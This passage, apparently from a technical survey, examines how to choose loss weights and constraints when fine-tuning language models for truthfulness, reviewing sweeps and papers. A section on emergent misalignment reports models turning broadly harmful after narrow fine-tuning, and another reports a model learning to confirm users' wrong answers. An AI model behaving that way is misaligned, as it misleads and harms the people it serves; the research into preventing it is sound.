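Two of Kaczér and colleagues' sweeps have the repeated seeds needed to estimate B and W. In one, they used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on 100 held-out problems with three seeds per setting. Accuracy was 66.3% before training and 90.7% after training without a KL penalty. With the penalty, it was 87.7% at λ = 0.1, 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1. The standard deviations were between 0.5 and 2.9 points. B is about 179 and W about 4.8, so the weight accounts for 97% of the variation among the runs with a penalty. The trade-off is gradual, and at λ = 1 the model was slightly less accurate than before training.

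The second sweep mixed batches of ordinary chat data into the same training. Accuracy was 93.0% with 1% chat data, 91.3% with 5%, 93.7% with 20%, 88.7% with 25% and 92.7% with 50%. The formula gives 38% for the weight's share, but with three seeds that estimate is very rough, and a test for any difference among the five means is not significant at the 5% level. Accuracy also doesn't steadily rise or fall as chat data increases. Noise seems the better explanation for the five-point drop between 20% and 25%, since accuracy was higher again at 50%, but someone who had run only those two settings might have looked for another cause.

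The share rises as the grid gets wider, so it can't be compared between sweeps that cover different ranges. It also measures only differences in means. In the made-up example, B is 2 and W is 79.5, which makes the numerator negative and the estimated share zero, even though changing the weight multiplied the standard deviation by eight. A report should therefore also give the spread across seeds at each weight.

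### Cheaper approximations

For a KL penalty, a researcher can learn a good deal about the effect of λ before training anything. Jiang and colleagues' exact solution gives the result of perfect training at any λ, and samples from the original model are enough to estimate it. Draw n answers to a question, score them with rewards r₁ to rₙ, and give answer i the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/λ)

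The weighted average Σ wᵢrᵢ estimates the average reward of a model trained perfectly at that λ. That model's KL divergence from the original model is the weighted average divided by λ, minus the logarithm of the unweighted average of exp(rᵢ/λ). Trying another λ means repeating the sum on the same samples. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proposes convergent estimators that use the original model's samples to recover the whole front between KL divergence and reward.

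In the earlier example, the original model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, so about 10 of 1,000 samples will be correct. With exactly 10, the estimate at λ = 0.2 is 60%, which is the true value. With 7 it would be 51%, and with 13 it would be 66%. If the researcher draws only 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that none is correct, and the estimate is then zero at every λ. So the method is unreliable when good answers are rare and λ is small.

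The estimates also assume a perfect optimiser. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* reports that GRPO and PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, fell short of the theoretical front. Best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to it, so trying N = 2, 4, 8 and 16 is another way to estimate the front roughly with little compute. The paper also shows that the gain in reward at the optimum equals λ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. If measurements of the two sides of this equation differ on a real run, the run has not reached the optimum for its λ, and the reweighted samples may be a poor guide to it.

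The low-compute sweep still needs a reward. If the rewards come from a proxy for truth, the sweep shows only how training affects the proxy. According to the same paper, the harm from an inaccurate proxy depends on its mean squared error and on 1/λ, so the estimates are least trustworthy when the penalty is weak.

Another shortcut starts from one trained model. The exact solution implies that its probabilities at a new weight λ′ are proportional to

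old probability × (trained probability / old probability)^(λ/λ′)

In the same example, training at λ = 0.3 raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 22%, which multiplies its odds by 28. Using the formula to halve λ squares that factor to 786 and raises the probability to 89%, the same as training at λ = 0.15 would give. For a language model, the practical version applies the formula to each token as the model writes. This is only an approximation, because it rescales each token's probabilities separately rather than the whole answer's. It requires running two models at once, but no new training.

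A cruder option is to average the parameters of two fine-tuned models in different proportions and test the results. If both losses are worse at the midpoint than at either end, the two models are probably different kinds of solution, so there may be a jump somewhere between their loss weights. Otherwise, neither averaging nor the decoding formula helps much in finding jumps, because both produce a smooth path between models even where a real run would produce one kind of solution or the other. They are useful for choosing a region of λ, but the chosen weight and its neighbours still need real training runs.

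### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as code with hidden security holes, can start to behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues compared five defences against it in a paper published at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, and swept the strength of most of them. Their scores measure harmful behaviour, not truth, but the weights serve the same purpose as in truthfulness tuning, balancing a loss that teaches a task against one that protects the rest of the model's behaviour.

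They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 bad answers in each of four domains. An automatic judge then scored the model on 24 general questions (eight questions in three formats each) and 30 held-out questions from the training domain. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions, which a defence should reduce. The second is the percentage in the training domain, which a defence should leave unchanged because a provider wants customers' fine-tuning to work.

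| KL weight λ | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 23.5 / 22.1 | 15.4 / 53.4 | 19.6 / 16.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 18.4 / 19.6 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 13.8 / 15.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 7.5 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 6.6 | 0.1 / 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 / 5.7 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 2.7 |

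The largest fall in general misalignment comes between weights of 0.03 and 0.1 in every domain except code. In the legal runs, it falls from 18.4 to 3.0%. With weights this far apart, a steep but gradual fall can look like a sudden one. The medical scores of 52.5, 35.8, 6.6 and 0.8% make a gradual fall more likely, because a model that switched between two kinds of behaviour would be unlikely to produce so many intermediate values. Answers to individual questions could still change abruptly, each at a different weight, but only scores for each question would show this.

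Each cell is a single run, and the training configuration lists one seed. The same paper's results for LDIFS, a defence that failed, give a rough idea of the noise. LDIFS penalises the squared distance between the tuned model's activations and the original model's. Across the same five weights, legal misalignment stayed between 25.3 and 26.9% and medical misalignment between 20.2 and 21.7%, close to the scores with no defence. If the penalty had no effect, these runs amount to repeats of the same experiment, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. That probably understates the variation between seeds, but a fall of 15 points is still far outside it. Incoherence is much noisier, ranging from 19 to 29% in the LDIFS runs on code.

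The LDIFS sweep was flat, but the penalty still had almost no effect at the largest λ tried. The grid may have stopped before the penalty became strong enough to matter, so the flat result shouldn't count as evidence that the method is insensitive to its weight. A plot of the LDIFS loss against λ would show whether it did. If the loss barely fell as λ increased, the next runs should use λ = 10 and 100.

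Kaczér and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 for their main KL results because it cut general misalignment by more than 90% and kept some of the behaviour in the training domain. For the legal runs at this weight, general misalignment is 2.21% in the main results, a cut of 91%, but 2.96% in the sweep, a cut of 88%, which falls short of that threshold. The two figures may come from separate runs of the same setting.

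The right weight also differs between domains. On code, λ = 0.03 removes 87% of the general misalignment with almost no loss in the training domain. The same λ removes only about half of it in the medical and security runs, and about a quarter in the legal runs. A provider who tuned the weight on code alone would greatly overestimate how much misalignment it removes in the other three domains.

### Interleaved safe data

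Adding safe examples to the fine-tuning data also effectively sets a loss weight. If the number of safe examples is 5% of the number of original examples, their average loss has a weight λ of about 0.05 in the total. Unlike raising the weight on the same examples, adding more safe examples also increases their variety.

Kaczér and colleagues tried shares of 1, 5, 20 and 50%, taken from a set of ordinary helpful conversations. In the medical runs, general misalignment fell steadily from 12.7% at the smallest share to 0.5% at the largest, while misalignment in the training domain hardly changed. But when the share rose from 5 to 20%, incoherent answers rose from 13.3 to 28.3%. The same step raised incoherence in the other three domains by 6 to 13 points. The rise in any one domain could be noise, but a rise in all four looks like a real side effect.

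They then chose safe examples by how much higher the loss was under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned model, favoring the largest gaps, instead of drawing them at random. They also left out refusals. This kept incoherence in the medical runs between 10.6% and 14.2%.

The methods are easier to compare by the range of weights that work. A defence meets both of the paper's benchmarks if it removes at least 90% of general misalignment and keeps at least 90% of the score in the training domain. No KL weight in the sweep meets both in any of the four domains. Randomly chosen data meets both in all four domains only at a share of 50%. Selected data does so at 5% and 50%, and at 20% it misses one of the eight targets (two per domain) by only 0.03 points. This nearly tenfold range seems a better reason to prefer selected data than any difference between the methods at their chosen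 settings.

The range did not fully carry over to a larger model. On Qwen2.5-32B, selected data at a share of 5% removed 92% of the misalignment on code and 90% on legal questions, but only 78% on medical and 86% on security questions. Larger shares removed more than 90% in all four domains, but the model then lost more than a tenth of what it should have learned in at least one of them. A sweep on a small model is still worth running, mainly to decide which values to test on the large one.

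### Harm to ordinary tasks

A sweep that measures only the problem behaviour won't show how the penalty affects harmless training. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with OpSwap, a task in which arithmetic operators change meaning, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 30 to 38% on the three versions with changed operators. With a KL penalty at λ = 0.1, it scored 0, 1 and 0%, the same as before training. When the operators kept their usual meaning, the model scored 48% with the penalty and 37% without it.

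The same λ did no harm on questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The penalised model scored 44.6%, and the model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 41.6%. Each score comes from a single run, but five repeats of ordinary fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the 3-point gain may be real.

The OpSwap result compares only λ = 0 with λ = 0.1, so the apparent flip could be either a sudden failure of learning somewhere between them or a gradual decline. A few runs at 0.01 and 0.03 would help distinguish the two and show whether any weight protects against misalignment while still letting the model learn the new operators. The same check is worth making in truthfulness tuning whenever the training data contains facts to which the original model assigns very low probability.

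### Extra weight on 300 alignment examples

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to keep bad behaviour from spreading when alignment data is scarce. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as the corrective data. Mixing these in without extra weight made the model's behaviour on general questions slightly worse. Giving them extra weight improved it, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty computed on the same examples achieved better combinations of general behaviour and medical learning. Results varied little from run to run, so the trade-off between the two seems to be real and gradual for both methods. The published curves plot one score against the other, so they don't show how quickly the model moves along them as the weight changes.

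The data used to compute the penalty could matter as much as the penalty's size. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the fine-tuning data, where it works against learning the task itself. Azarbal and colleagues used separate alignment examples, which constrains the medical answers less. This could be why a λ large enough to stop general misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments also removed about a third of the medical behaviour.

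A commenter on the post pointed out that the KL penalty's advantage over extra weight is a little puzzling. If the corrective answers are samples from the original model, their average token loss equals one direction of the KL divergence plus a constant, so extra weight and a KL penalty should push the model the same way on average. The 300 answers may have come from somewhere else, which would break the equivalence. The penalty also compares the probabilities of every possible next token, while ordinary training uses only the token in the example, so each example provides more information under the penalty. This might matter a lot with so few examples.

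Kaczér and colleagues tested something similar by replacing the answers in their randomly chosen safe data with the original model's own. At a share of 5%, general misalignment was almost unchanged (4.5% against 4.4% in the medical runs), but the models gave fewer incoherent answers. The appendix is the better source for this comparison, because the text gives a share of 5% for every variant, but the main results for the 7-billion-parameter model are identical to the appendix's results at 20%.

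The second setting in Azarbal and colleagues' post is closer to truthfulness. They trained Gemma-2b-it, a small model, on greatest-common-divisor problems in which any answer the user proposed was correct. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. Their corrective data were replies that reject false claims about capital cities. The 95% confidence intervals over six seeds were wide for every method and for training with no correction. A KL penalty looked promising, but the results are too noisy to support a choice between methods, let alone between weights.

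They also found that corrective data about greatest common divisors was the only kind that stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic. A researcher who tuned λ on questions about capital cities could therefore find a weight that works well on those questions but has no effect on the mathematics questions, which is the practical reason to score a sweep on more than one set.

In a toy version of the problem, they trained Gemma to assign colours to points based on an accompanying word, then retrained it on one category of words with the colours changed. It forgot the correct colours for every other category. Adding training data for a single word from another category restored the correct colours for that word, but usually for little else. With five words, categories outside the added data also began to improve. They varied the number of examples, not their weight, but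 the result suggests that raising λ on a handful of examples is a poor substitute for adding more varied ones.

### Representation tuning for honesty

Ackerman's work on representation tuning is the clearest case of a researcher changing their mind about adding a second loss. In an early write-up, Ackerman dropped the combination of an activation loss and a token loss as too tricky to get right and ultimately unnecessary, but the later paper uses it. The activation loss is half of one minus the cosine similarity between the model's activations and an honesty direction, and it is multiplied by 0.5 to limit overfitting. The token loss has a lower weight, which the paper doesn't specify.

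The tuned Llama-2-13b-chat did better than the original on two small tests of honesty, with two other language models as judges. On 20 morally ambiguous questions, one judge rated the tuned model more honest on 65% and the original on 15%, with the rest tied. The other judge's ratings were nearly the same. On 21 prompts that give the model an incentive to lie, one judge rated the tuned model more honest on 71% and the other on 76%. A model trained with the token loss alone showed no significant difference from the original on either test.

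These results show that at least one combination of the two losses works. Without a sweep, they don't show how precisely the weight has to be set, or whether the behaviour jumps or changes gradually as the weight changes. Precision seems to matter. Ackerman warns that pushing the activations too far easily produces gibberish, and calls careful tuning of the hyperparameters crucial. The early write-up also reported nonsense when training drove the activation loss too low. The comparison with the token-only model is harder to interpret because Ackerman trained more of the network's modules for that model and used a learning rate ten times lower. Anyone reusing the method should sweep the token weight over at least a hundredfold range and count incoherent answers at each value.

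### Confidence losses and wrong-answer penalties

Experiments with the confidence loss tend to use one or two weights, usually 0.5 or 0.75. Burns and colleagues left their largest model out of the tuning, so the 0.75 they used for it was extrapolated from smaller models.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, tested the confidence loss on GPT-2 models that learned to judge which of two replies was more harmless. Over three seeds, it improved results modestly, much less than it did for the largest students in Burns and colleagues' experiments. They also replaced the standard main loss with a reversed one, which makes the student focus on the answers its supervisor is confident about. The reversed loss consistently did better than the standard one when each was combined with the confidence loss. Changing the main loss also changes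 the size of its gradient, so λ needs a new sweep after the switch.

All these experiments compare training with and without the confidence loss, so they can show that a particular weight helps, but not whether nearby weights would too. One could look for a threshold in a real model, like the 0.375 in the earlier worked example, by sweeping λ from 0.2 to 0.6 and recording which of the student's initial answers stay the same after training, which requires no truth labels.

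*TruthRL* sweeps the wrong-answer penalty in just three runs, at confidence thresholds of 25, 50 and 75%. The results fit a trade-off, but three points across a ninefold range of λ are too few to tell whether abstention rises gradually or all at once. The natural next step would be to add runs at thresholds of 40 and 60% (λ = 0.67 and 1.5), with several seeds at each and a separate count of declined answers.

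## Replacing the weight with a constraint

With all of these sweeps, somebody has to pick λ before training starts. Often that person has a limit in mind, such as how far the outputs may drift from the original model's, and λ is only an indirect way to impose it. Constrained training takes the limit as its input and adjusts λ during the run.

### The update rule

The trainer picks ε, the highest auxiliary loss they will accept, and the problem becomes

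minimise L_main subject to L_aux ≤ ε

λ starts at zero, and each training step makes two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (L_aux − ε))

parameters ← parameters − learning rate × gradient of (L_main + λ·L_aux)

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. Suppose L_aux is a KL penalty and ε is 0.05 nats per token. If the measured KL is 0.08 and η = 1, λ rises by 0.03 at that step. It keeps rising, strengthening the pull toward the original model, until the KL falls below 0.05. Then λ shrinks and the main loss regains influence. If λ never stops growing, the model probably can't meet the limit.

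A fixed weight is the special case η = 0. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that constraints should replace fixed weights wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. In one of their tests, a small classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as values of η, 15 did. Accuracy was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight that met the requirement. They concede that a finer grid might have found a good weight between 1 and 2.15. Using the constraint added about 5% to the computation in this test and under 2% in a larger one.

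The rule also works on language models. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), λ rose while the model's harmfulness cost was above the limit and fell once the cost dropped below it. That run took 20 steps, but it started from a model already trained at a fixed λ of 2.

### Oscillation and damping

On the quarter-circle front from earlier, the limit y ≤ 0.6 makes (0.8, 0.6) the best achievable point, and no fixed weight reaches it. Ramirez and colleagues show that the matching multiplier is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, but fixing λ at 0.75 doesn't help. The total loss x + 0.75y is 1.25 at (0.8, 0.6), 1 at (1, 0) and 0.75 at (0, 1). The point we want has the highest total loss on the arc, so gradient descent moves away from it.

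Letting λ move isn't quite enough either. If the model slides toward (0, 1), y exceeds 0.6 and λ grows until it pushes the model back. By the time y returns to 0.6, λ is well above 0.75, so the model overshoots toward (1, 0). λ then falls, the model slides back, and the cycle repeats. Degrave and Korshunova saw this behaviour on a concave front and pointed out that a researcher can make such a run look good by choosing when to stop it. The stopping step is then a hidden hyperparameter, and choosing it well requires the same missing data as choosing λ.

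The remedy, which Platt and Barr published in 1988 as the modified differential method of multipliers, adds a term that reacts to the current violation. The parameter update uses

λ_used = λ + d × (L_aux − ε)

in place of λ, where d is the damping constant. With d = 10, the term adds 1 to the weight at y = 0.7 and subtracts 1 at y = 0.5, so the correction arrives at once instead of building up over many steps. It is zero at the limit, so it doesn't change which point satisfies the problem. Its effect on the parameters is the same as adding (d/2)(y − ε)² to the loss, and on the arc this turns the peak at (0.8, 0.6) into a valley once d exceeds 1.25/0.64, or about 1.95. With enough damping, Ramirez and colleagues reached the correct point at every limit they tested, including 0.6.

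The short code sample in Degrave and Korshunova's post lets λ_used go negative. If the model is well within the limit and λ is zero, the damping term then needlessly pushes the auxiliary loss up toward ε. Replacing a negative λ_used with zero fixes this.

The combination is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, because λ accumulates past violations and the damping term is proportional to the present one. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) found that their controller fixed the oscillation, while momentum, the usual way to smooth an optimiser, did not. η and d still need tuning, and estimates of L_aux from small batches make λ jitter. But if η or d is badly chosen, the auxiliary loss swings around ε or settles in the wrong place, which is visible in the training log without truth labels.

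### Choosing the limit

If the Pareto front is convex, a constraint is more convenient to control than a fixed weight, but it doesn't reach any additional points. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a version of this for a limit on KL divergence, showing that when the training objective is strictly concave in the output probabilities, each limit that binds has a penalty weight that gives exactly the same solution.

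A limit is more convenient than a weight partly because the result can be less sensitive to it. For the question that the original model answers correctly 1% of the time, a KL weight λ of 0.2 raises the probability of a correct answer to 60%, at a KL divergence of about 2.1 nats. Lowering λ by 10% raises that probability to 72%, whereas raising the limit on KL by 10% raises it only to 64%. A limit also keeps its meaning when the scale of the main loss changes, and its value can be interpreted directly. For example, a limit of 0.1 on total variation distance means that at most a tenth of the probability may move from some tokens to others.

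Someone still has to choose ε. The 2025 paper on constrained alignment set its limit at 1.495 because that value gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, which is also how people choose weights. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may work better than a constraint for a soft preference or a proxy with no clear threshold.

How useful a limit is without truth labels depends on what it limits. A team can decide from its users' needs that the model may decline at most 15% of questions, and it can count the declined questions without knowing which answers are true. A 5% limit on false answers is just as easy to state, but checking it requires truth labels. A KL limit can be checked without them, but finding out whether a model limited to 0.05 nats per token is more truthful than one limited to 0.1 still requires a selection set or a proxy. Any limit met on the training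 data may also be exceeded on new questions.

A limit on an average can still allow bad individual cases. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, gave each training example its own limit and multiplier, and compared this with an average limit and a fixed weight on models of up to 7 billion parameters. In a safety task, the average loss over the worst 5% of test examples was 0.09 with individual limits, 0.31 with an average limit and 0.32 with a fixed weight. On a passage-ranking task, neither a tighter average limit nor a larger fixed weight got rid of the large violations. The model with individual safety limits refused every unsafe prompt and lost 5% of its win rate on ordinary instructions, while matching that refusal rate with an average limit reduced the win rate by 9%.

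Individual limits can be too strict, so Hounie and colleagues also let examples exceed them for a penalty. Halving that penalty from 20 to 10 lowered the share of harmless responses from 77% to 60%, so the penalty acts much like the loss weight the constraint was meant to replace. In truthfulness tuning, strict KL limits on every answer would also preserve misconceptions. Correcting the 1% answer above takes about 2 nats, and a limit tight enough to keep all the text fluent could easily rule that out.

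### Honesty steering with terms that switch off

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses constraints in a method for honesty that needs no labelled answers. The method trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, with a setting that runs from −1 to +1. One end should make the model more honest and the other less. The training data are 800 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, "honest" or "dishonest", and the method uses the model's activations from before the model writes an answer.

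The main loss rewards the adapter for shifting those activations in opposite directions at the two ends of the dial. A coherence term limits how much probability may move between next tokens. The limit is 0.3 × √(H + 0.1), where H is the entropy of the original model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. This allows 9.5% of the probability to move when the original model is certain (H = 0) and 31% when H is 1 nat. An ordering term requires the model's preference between two paired texts to move in opposite directions at +1 and −1.

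Both terms are zero once the model satisfies them. A KL penalty pulls the model toward the original at any distance from it, but the coherence term is zero within its limit and rises steeply just outside. Any λ large enough to keep the main loss from pushing the model past that limit should therefore give roughly the same model, so the exact value matters less than in an ordinary weighted sum.

Several constants remain:

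- the scale (0.3) and the floor (0.1) in the coherence limit
- λ, the steepness of the penalty outside the limit
- a smoothing constant that sets how far the worst tokens dominate the penalty
- a margin in the main loss and another in the ordering term
- a warm-up that keeps the ordering term off for the first half of training

Without the warm-up, Clark's score fell from about 15 to below 1. The score counts answers to moral dilemmas that change in the intended direction and subtracts for side effects. Removing the ordering term altogether lowered the score only from 21.4 to 17.5, which is within the noise of three seeds. On this evidence, dropping the term would be simpler than timing it carefully. The same doesn't apply to the coherence term, since the score fell to 5.2 without it.

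Training also doesn't determine which end of the dial is honest, because that depends on the seed. Clark identifies the honest end afterwards with a small validation set, which should need few labels. On Gemma-3-1B, about 30% of the honesty dilemmas changed answer and about 2% changed the wrong way, so 40 labelled dilemmas would give around 12 changes, nearly all in the same direction. Choosing all the constants above on labelled data would take far more labels. Clark mentions over 2,400 runs in sweeps on small models.

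The standard deviation of scores across seeds is typically 5 to 7 points. The main result on Gemma-3-1B is 31.2, compared with 13.0 for a carefully engineered prompt, but the full method scores only 21.4 on the same model in the ablation study. Most random initialisations failed on models above 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B did worse than simple prompting even after a search over settings. The adapter also changed 47% of the answers to control questions, such as arithmetic and favourite colours, compared with 13% for a simple prompt. The test measures choices between honesty and other values, not whether the model's factual answers are true.

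### Gradient projection

Another way to avoid a weight is to remove the part of the main gradient that affects the auxiliary loss. If g_main and g_aux are the two gradients, training uses

g = g_main − (g_main · g_aux / ‖g_aux‖²) × g_aux

For g_main = (2, −1) and g_aux = (0, 1), the result is (2, 0). A small step along this vector leaves the auxiliary loss unchanged. Multiplying g_aux by 100 gives the same result, so there is no λ to sweep and the units of the auxiliary loss don't matter.

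Azarbal and colleagues tested this method in their experiments on limiting the side effects of fine-tuning, taking g_aux from their alignment examples. On the sycophancy task, they plotted it as a single point, while the other methods had curves. That point had the best position on the plot, but the results are too noisy to rank the methods. On the medical task, the method was not among the best.

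Because projection has no weight, a researcher who finds it too cautious can't adjust the trade-off. The formula also removes the shared part of the gradients even when following it would reduce both losses, unless the code projects only when the gradients conflict. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's update after the projection, so the actual step may no longer be at right angles to g_aux. If the auxiliary loss is a KL penalty toward the starting model, projection can't work at the first step, because the penalty's gradient is zero there. Projection also protects only what the auxiliary data covers, so it still needs good alignment examples.

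### Automatic balancing

Other methods keep the weights but set them by a formula. A simple one divides each loss by its most recent value, so that every term contributes about 1 to the total. With two losses, this amounts to weighting the auxiliary loss by λ = L_main/L_aux, updated throughout training. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this rule and reports that it gave the best results in its experiments.

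Equal losses don't imply equal influence, however. *D2ML* (2026) applied a close variant of the rule to a model that predicts three kinds of drug-screening result. One task made up 82% of the total loss before balancing and 34% after. But before balancing it had supplied only 14.5% of the summed gradient norms, so the rule reduced the weight on a task that already had little influence.

With a KL penalty, the rule is harmful because it can keep the model at its starting point. Dividing each loss by its current value gives the gradient of log L_main + log L_aux, so training in effect minimises the product of the two losses, which is zero for a model that hasn't moved. If the main loss is 1.2 and the KL is 0.01, λ is 120, and it grows as the KL shrinks. The same problem applies to any auxiliary loss that can reach zero, including a squared distance between activations.

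### Fixed weights against specialised optimisers

Two 2022 papers questioned whether projection, balancing and similar methods do better than fixed weights. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al.) found that adding the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat the specialised optimisers. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani et al.) compared five such methods with a sweep of fixed weights, using translation models trained on pairs of languages. On English to French and Chinese, the results of every specialised method lay on the Pareto front that the fixed weights traced. In most runs, the automatically chosen weights barely changed during training. Computing a separate gradient for each task cut training speed from about 12 steps a second to 5.

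The two groups disagree about equal weights. When Xin and colleagues trained on French and a much smaller amount of Romanian data, a fixed split of roughly 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages. The automatic methods stayed near equal weights and did clearly worse. On a street-scene task where one loss was ten times the other, most of the best models gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. Their claim is therefore about well-tuned fixed weights, and they call the grid search needed to tune them computationally prohibitive.

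Later work has not settled the matter. Hu and colleagues replied with the theory described earlier, in which fixed weights miss parts of some fronts. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) lists several studies in which uniform weights performed on par with adaptive ones, and *AutoScale* calls finding good fixed weights efficiently a major open challenge. In the most recent comparison, *Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), adaptive weights on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model beat the best fixed weight by 0.65 points under one way of sampling the data and by 0.03 under another. But the adaptive method has its own step-size schedule, and under the first kind of sampling its scores ranged from 23.6 to 25.0 across four schedules, with two of the four below the best fixed weight's 24.4.

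Tuning requires data on which to compare runs. For the street scenes, Xin and colleagues set aside 595 labelled training images to choose settings. Truthfulness tuning would need a set of trusted answers, which the researcher lacks. Xin and colleagues also found that the ranking of the specialised methods changed with the importance given to each language, so even with plentiful labels the researcher would still have to make a value judgement.

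Without held-out truth data, the constraint should be compared with the fixed weight the researcher would otherwise have guessed. Kurin and colleagues' results make equal weights a reasonable guess when the losses are similar in kind. A token loss and an activation loss differ in kind, so adding them at λ = 1 is arbitrary. An effective weight of 1 is a better guess, but it isn't based on any information about which answers are true.

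## Choosing a weight with no truth labels

Without truth labels, a researcher who has trained models at several values of the loss weight λ needs a proxy that ranks the models as truth labels would. Candidates include agreement with fallible labels, consistency between answers, and accuracy on questions easy enough to check. Each depends on an assumption about how the proxy relates to truth on the questions that matter, and the researcher can't test that assumption because those questions have no trusted answers.

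### Topics left out of training

Researchers in image classification met the same difficulty in a field called domain generalisation. They train a model on several kinds of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and want it to work on a kind it has never seen, so they have to choose loss weights and other settings without labelled examples of that kind. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, pointed out that some papers in the field didn't explain how they had chosen, and so might have used the test data. They trained 45,900 networks on seven datasets and compared three selection rules:

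- accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains
- accuracy on a whole domain left out of training, averaged over runs that each leave out a different one
- oracle selection, using labelled examples from the test domain

The choice of rule mattered most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours predict the label differently in each domain. The methods tested on it included invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which adds a weighted penalty meant to stop a model from relying on features like colour.

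| Selection rule | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Left-out domains | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle selection | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The penalty appears to add 12 points with oracle selection, but it adds nothing when the weight is chosen using held-out examples from the training domains. On the other six datasets, the selection rule mattered much less, and ordinary training averaged 69.5, 68.7 and 70.7% under the three rules. So the danger of choosing the wrong rule is greatest when a feature predicts the label in the training data but points to the wrong label elsewhere.

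On most everyday questions, the answer people repeat most often is true, but TruthfulQA consists of questions where a popular answer is false. A λ that looks best on everyday questions could therefore produce a model that has learned to give popular answers.

A researcher with trusted training answers on ten topics would apply the left-out rule to truthfulness by training ten models at each weight, leaving a different topic out of each, and averaging the scores on the missing topics. Testing six weights would take 60 runs, not counting repeats with new seeds. This assumes that the topics in real use differ from the training topics about as much as the training topics differ from one another. Scores on ten school subjects, for example, would be weak evidence of how truthful a model is about folk beliefs.

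The rule's poor result on Colored MNIST may overstate its weakness. The dataset has only three domains, so with one reserved for testing and another left out, each model trains on a single domain, leaving IRM no other domain to compare it with. Ten topics would avoid this problem. But the left-out rule also did slightly worse than held-out examples on several of the other datasets, and it required much more computation.

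Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. Later work mostly confirms the difficulty. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that saved models with high accuracy on the training domains often did badly on the test domain, and attributes this to misleading features in the validation data. In *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023), selection using held-out examples from the training domains helped most existing methods but slightly hurt one of the paper's own, so the choice of selection rule can change which method seems better.

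Language-model researchers found something similar even when the domain stayed the same. Earlier experiments in few-shot learning, where a model gets only a handful of examples, had often used large held-out sets to choose the prompt. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) tested ways to choose a prompt using only those few examples. Cross-validation and a rule based on how compactly a model can encode the examples were only marginally better than choosing at random, and much worse than using held-out examples. They also often chose a prompt that was much worse than a random one. A selection rule can therefore do harm, and a random or default choice is a fair baseline for any of the proxies below.

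### Agreement with weak or human labels

The easiest proxy is agreement with labels that are known to be imperfect, whether they come from people or from a weaker model. The researcher sets some of these labels aside and picks the λ whose fine-tuned model agrees with them most often.

Suppose a teacher answers yes/no questions with 80% accuracy. One student copies the teacher exactly, so it agrees 100% of the time and is 80% accurate. Another student is 90% accurate, and its errors are independent of the teacher's. It agrees with the teacher when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%), for a total of 74%. The copy therefore scores 26 points higher on agreement, although it is 10 points less accurate.

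If students' errors were independent of the teacher's, agreement with the teacher would rank the students correctly. A student with accuracy a would agree with this teacher at a rate of 0.2 + 0.6a, which rises with a. But a student trained on the teacher's labels learns some of the teacher's errors, and changing λ can change how many, so the independence assumption fails when the researcher compares students trained with different values of λ.

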